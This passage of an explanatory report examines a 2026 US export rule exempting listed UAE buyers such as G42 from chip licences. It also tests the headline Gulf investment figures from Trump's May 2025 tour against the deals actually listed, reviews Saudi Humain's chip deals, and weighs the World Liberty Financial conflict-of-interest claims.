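| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No | The bureau intends to review its applications favourably |
| Other companies | No | May apply to join the list |

Much of the commentary missed this distinction. Just Security wrote that the department had lifted restrictions on chip exports to the UAE, which is true only for the listed buyers. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) makes a similar complaint about press coverage. Still, the list includes G42 and most of the big American cloud companies, which were the intended buyers under the May 2025 plan, and the rule sets no limit on how many chips they can import. The rule contains no equivalent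 of the reported quota, with its four-fifths share for American companies.

The exemption for the armed forces is also a significant addition. In May 2025 the Commerce Department reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and Reuters' sources described a split between G42 and American companies. Neither account mentioned direct sales to the Emirati military.

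For the listed buyers, the rule removed the main tool Washington had used to enforce the May 2025 safeguards. In November the department could attach security and reporting conditions to G42's licences, but it cannot do this for buyers that need no licence. Just Security argues that this ends the limits on remote access by Chinese users, since those limits came through the licences.

Some protections remain. Every end user of the chips must be on the approved list, and the usual prohibitions on dangerous end uses and blacklisted users still apply. Exporters who knowingly take part in diversion still break the law. The bureau also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. The rule does not specify whether a customer who rents the chips over the internet counts as an end user. G42 may well keep running its own security system, but the rule does not make that a condition of buying chips.

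Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reports that the administration ignored warnings from career staff at the Commerce Department, citing three former officials and two other people. Warren took this up in a letter to Lutnick on 5 August, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She pointed out that, unlike every other country in A:5, the UAE belongs to none of the multilateral groups whose members coordinate their export controls. She also asked what analysis the department had done of the risk that Chinese military or intelligence agencies might use G42's chips. She overstates the exemption when she writes that G42 receives "other sensitive U.S. technology" without a licence, because the rule exempts G42 only for advanced computing items.

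Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and that his company maintained the new status would strengthen AI security. The department bases its case on the UAE's record as a partner and its commitment to controlling sensitive exports. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China.

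The UAE did reportedly make one promise, that G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners, which would give Washington more oversight of it. The rule puts some pressure on G42 to follow through, because G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approval if they have not "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The commerce secretary would decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives no formal role to the Pentagon, where some officials had doubted that G42 would ever break with China. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule also does not define what would make G42 American. It is therefore unclear whether a change of shareholders would be enough or whether the company would also have to move its headquarters or replace Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman.

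## The other deals of the Gulf trip

The White House presented the AI agreement as one part of a tour about investment. Its fact sheet from Abu Dhabi starts with aircraft, an aluminium smelter and oil. The agreement appears later, in a sub-point, as something that "supports" the $1.4 trillion investment the UAE had promised in March.

The exhibition Trump toured the next morning had a similar balance, with five stands on energy, health care, aviation, aluminium and culture. G42's chief executive spoke at the health care stand. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the trip incredible "in terms of bringing foreign direct investment into the U.S.", according to The American Presidency Project's transcript. Trump joked that the president of the United States was "doing the selling". By the end of the tour he had raised his estimate of the investment his presidency had attracted from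 $10 trillion to perhaps $13 trillion.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

In Riyadh on 13 May, Trump announced that Saudi Arabia would invest $600 billion in the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025) lists the first deals. The largest is an arms sale of nearly $142 billion, which is an American export rather than a Saudi investment. Next comes $80 billion that Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD, Uber and the Saudi data-centre developer DataVolt were to invest "in both countries". The document does not break this down by country. DataVolt also planned to put $20 billion into AI data centres and energy infrastructure in the United States.

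Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* (2025) added up the list and got $282.8 billion, less than half of the announced $600 billion. The White House declined to give Axios more detail and repeated the $600 billion figure. Axios also noted that Trump secured a similar Saudi pledge of $450 billion in 2017 and that not all of it materialised. Saudi Arabia raised the $600 billion pledge to nearly $1 trillion when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S.*

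Qatar's headline figure was twice the original Saudi one. On 14 May Trump signed an agreement in Doha to "generate an economic exchange worth at least $1.2 trillion", a phrase that could cover trade in both directions over any number of years. Semafor's *Qatar commits more than $200 billion in US investment* (2025) put that figure at about six times Qatar's gross domestic product. The deals announced came to $243.5 billion.

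That smaller figure does match the items in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $1.2 Trillion Economic Commitment in Qatar* (2025), but some are much firmer than others. They include $38 billion of "potential" defence investments, projects worth "up to" $97 billion won by the engineering company Parsons, and $8.5 billion of energy projects that were already active. Of the remaining $100 billion, $96 billion is an order by Qatar Airways for up to 210 Boeing aircraft. The list contains a quantum computing venture but no AI deal.

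### The UAE's $200 billion

The White House announced "over $200 billion in commercial deals" in Abu Dhabi. Three of the items have a price:

- $14.5 billion for 28 Boeing aircraft for Etihad Airways;
- $4 billion for an aluminium smelter in Oklahoma, developed by Emirates Global Aluminium;
- $60 billion for oil and gas production by ExxonMobil, Occidental Petroleum and EOG Resources with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company.

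They add up to $78.5 billion. The fact sheet also lists $181 billion beside a cloud project by Amazon, the Emirati telecoms company e& and the UAE's Cybersecurity Council, but this is a forecast of the project's contribution to the UAE's digital economy by 2033. Nobody had agreed to spend that amount, and none of it is described as coming to the United States.

The listed figures add up to $259.5 billion with the forecast, but fall more than $120 billion short of the headline figure without it. The White House did not publish how it calculated the headline figure. It may have included the forecast, or it may have included unlisted deals, since it calls the listed ones "just a few of the many".

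The $60 billion also seems to flow mostly the other way, from American companies into Emirati oil and gas. At the exhibition Sultan Al Jaber, the UAE's industry minister, told Trump that "our partners have committed in new investments worth $60 billion", with the American oil executives standing beside him. EOG's chief executive said his company was excited to get a concession in Abu Dhabi. A year later the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* placed the production "in the U.A.E." The American companies presumably expect to profit from their investment.

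The Etihad order is a purchase, which leaves the smelter as the only priced item that is clearly an Emirati investment in the United States. The White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) had already listed the smelter on 21 March, without a price.

### The "over $2 trillion" and the $1.4 trillion

The White House said the Abu Dhabi deals brought investment agreements in the Gulf to "over $2 trillion". It got there by adding the three headline figures:

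| Stop | Headline figure | What the White House called it | Value of listed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $600 billion | A commitment to invest in the United States | $282.8 billion |
| Qatar | $1.2 trillion | An "economic exchange" | $243.5 billion |
| UAE | $200 billion | "Commercial deals" | $78.5 billion, without the forecast |
| Total | $2 trillion | "Investment agreements" | $604.8 billion |

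The listed deals add up to less than a third of the total, and many are arms or aircraft sales. The total also combines an investment pledge, a trade forecast and a set of contracts, so it isn't a measure of how much the Gulf states will invest in America.

The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion in March 2025 as a ten-year "investment framework" for AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. In May the White House called the pledge "previously committed" and said the new deals built on it. The pledge is not part of the $2 trillion, but both figures include the smelter, so adding them would count some money twice.

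Few of the plans behind the pledge were public in March, and some were older than the pledge. The White House named an AI infrastructure fund that would try to raise up to $100 billion, a $25 billion energy and data-centre initiative and a $1.2 billion minerals partnership. It also named the smelter and a gas export project but gave no price for either. Counting the fund's full $100 billion, the priced items make up about 9% of the $1.4 trillion, but not all of that money would be Emirati, since BlackRock and Microsoft are partners in the fund. *UAE commits to $1.4 trillion US investment, White House says*, by Holland and Maccioni of Reuters, identified the smelter as a new pledge and noted that the companies had already announced other items.

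### What the UAE has invested since

In June 2026 Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Howard Lutnick reviewed a progress report that showed the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", according to the UAE Embassy. The embassy did not give the targets or the amount invested. Spread evenly over ten years, the pledge would come to $140 billion a year, but the first-year target may have been much lower.

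The best public count comes from the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council, a lobby group that helped organise the business roundtable during Trump's visit. In May 2026 it reported "more than $100 billion in investments, purchases, and deals" announced since the visit. Semafor repeated the figure under the heading of the UAE delivering on its pledge, which is generous because the council counts announcements and includes business in both directions. Its list includes the $60 billion in Emirati oil and gas, and airliner orders of $38 billion by Emirates, $14.5 billion by Etihad and $13 billion by Flydubai. These four items total $125.5 billion, and none is an Emirati investment in an American business.

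Emirati firms have also made real investments. MGX, the Abu Dhabi AI investor, and the American firm Silver Lake bought 51% of Altera, Intel's programmable-chip business. MGX also took part in the purchase of Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion. XRG, the international arm of ADNOC, acquired 11.7% of the first phase of a gas export project in Texas. The council rarely gives the Emirati share of the price, so the Emirati investment in these deals can't be totalled.

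Al Jaber told Trump in May 2025 that Emirati energy investments in the United States stood at $70 billion and would grow by $370 billion over ten years, or $37 billion a year if the growth were even. A year later the council put them at $85 billion, an increase of $15 billion. The two totals may not cover the same assets, and large energy projects rarely proceed at an even pace, but these figures do not support the claim of being well ahead. The embassy said in June 2026 that the company was still "advancing plans to build" the smelter.

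Trade figures are firmer than the sums announced in Abu Dhabi. US goods exports to the UAE rose 16% in 2025, to $31.4 billion, which is small compared with those sums.

### Humain and G42

Saudi Arabia also had an AI deal, though the White House's list for Riyadh names neither of the two main companies involved. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched that month. On 13 May, Humain and NVIDIA (2025) announced plans for data centres of up to 500 megawatts, with "several hundred thousand" advanced chips over five years. The first phase would use 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The same day, AMD (2025), Nvidia's main American rival, announced another 500 megawatts with Humain, at a cost of up to $10 billion.

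The Saudi numbers came from named companies, while the figure of 500,000 chips a year for the UAE came from anonymous sources. The UAE had at least promised protections against diversion, but neither the White House nor the two chip companies announced any security terms for Saudi Arabia.

The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, of 19 November 2025, gives both buyers the same chip limit and conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the approvals as a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy".

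| | UAE and G42 | Saudi Arabia and Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, as of May 2025 | 500,000 a year, a fifth of them for G42 (unnamed sources) | 18,000 at first, several hundred thousand over five years |
| Planned capacity, as of May 2025 | 5 GW, starting with 1 GW | Up to 500 MW with Nvidia and 500 MW with AMD |
| Security terms announced in May 2025 | Protections against diversion, closer alignment with US rules | None |
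| November 2025 approval | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | The same |
| First delivery reported | May 2026 | December 2025 |
| July 2026 export rule | G42 exempt from licences until April 2027 | Not covered |

Saudi Gazette's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of latest NVIDIA AI chips* (2025) reported that Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the shipment on 29 December 2025. The announcement came less than six weeks after the approval and about four months before the UAE's ambassador confirmed a delivery to his country. Amin did not say how many chips Humain had received.

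Humain has also started using chips, on a modest scale. AMD had promised its first substantial capacity by early 2026 and announced on 31 August that its systems were live and serving customers (AMD, 2026). The next phase, of up to 250 megawatts, is due to start in 2027. An Nvidia cluster is running work for the Saudi commerce ministry, but Middle East AI News calls it a small fraction of what Humain has committed to build.

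Those commitments kept growing. In November 2025 Humain and Nvidia raised their plan to as many as 600,000 chips over three years, some of them in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported two more deals from the same week, one with Amazon for 150,000 chips in a Riyadh "AI Zone" and one for a 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI. The concrete steps since then have been smaller. In September 2026 MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that building had begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea.

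In October Humain announced another 84 megawatts of AI capacity with Nvidia, which it estimated at about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 megawatts of this is for an unnamed American customer. The expansion would bring Humain's total, including the original 18,000, to about 45,000 chips. If all of them are for use in Saudi Arabia, Humain may need approval for more than the 35,000 approved in November 2025.

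### World Liberty Financial

Critics of the UAE agreement discussed it alongside two private deals involving World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in September 2024. Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and his own sons were co-founders.

In the first deal, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon secretly agreed on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, to pay about $500 million for 49% of World Liberty, the Trump family's company. Senate Banking Democrats, citing press accounts, say at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front and at least $31 million to the Witkoff family. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, then joined World Liberty's board. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase on 31 January 2026. When Trump stood beside the model of the campus in May 2025,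 the public did not know that Sheikh Tahnoon, who had bargained for the chips, had invested in World Liberty.

The second deal was public from the start. At the beginning of May 2025, two weeks before the unveiling, World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. A USD1 token is meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer takes in a dollar for each token, holds the money in safe assets and keeps the interest, so World Liberty would earn money for as long as Binance held the tokens. Bloomberg calculated that a 4% return on $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. Binance still held the tokens that July.

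In June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff listed ten policy actions that had benefited the UAE since Trump took office. Those closest to the unveiling were a faster review process for trusted foreign investors, announced on 8 May 2025, and the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule and approval of a $1.4 billion arms sale, both on 13 May. Later actions included the dismissal of a federal lawsuit against Binance, a pardon for its founder and the November chip approval. The staff wrote that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. Senator Warren raised the issue again in August, in her letter to Lutnick about the July export rule.

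World Liberty denied any connection. Its spokesman, David Wachsman, said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the January 2025 transaction, and that it had nothing to do with chip policy. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has said that his assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. On the Emirati side, the embassy's June 2026 review of the year's investments does not mention World Liberty. (The Business Council's list does include a $100 million purchase of World Liberty tokens by another investor, the Aqua1 Foundation.)

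The dates are well documented, and so is the conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, since the president's family took money from a foreign official whose requests were before the president's government. The evidence that the money changed a decision is much weaker, and the Senate staff cite no document or witness showing that it did. The New York Times investigated the stablecoin and chip deals in September 2025, before the 49% stake was public, and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

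Some of the ten actions are also weak evidence that the administration favoured the UAE. The AI Diffusion Rule applied to most of the world, and the administration rescinded it for everyone. The November approval gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same as the UAE's G42, and the Senate staff do not allege that Saudi Arabia had a stake in World Liberty. The July 2026 rule is harder to dismiss on these grounds because it applied only to the UAE, although the Commerce Department had another explanation for it, which was the country's help against Iran.

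None of this rules out influence, since an investor can gain access and goodwill without an explicit bargain. The people best placed to know, including Tahnoon and Witkoff, had reasons to keep quiet about the stake.
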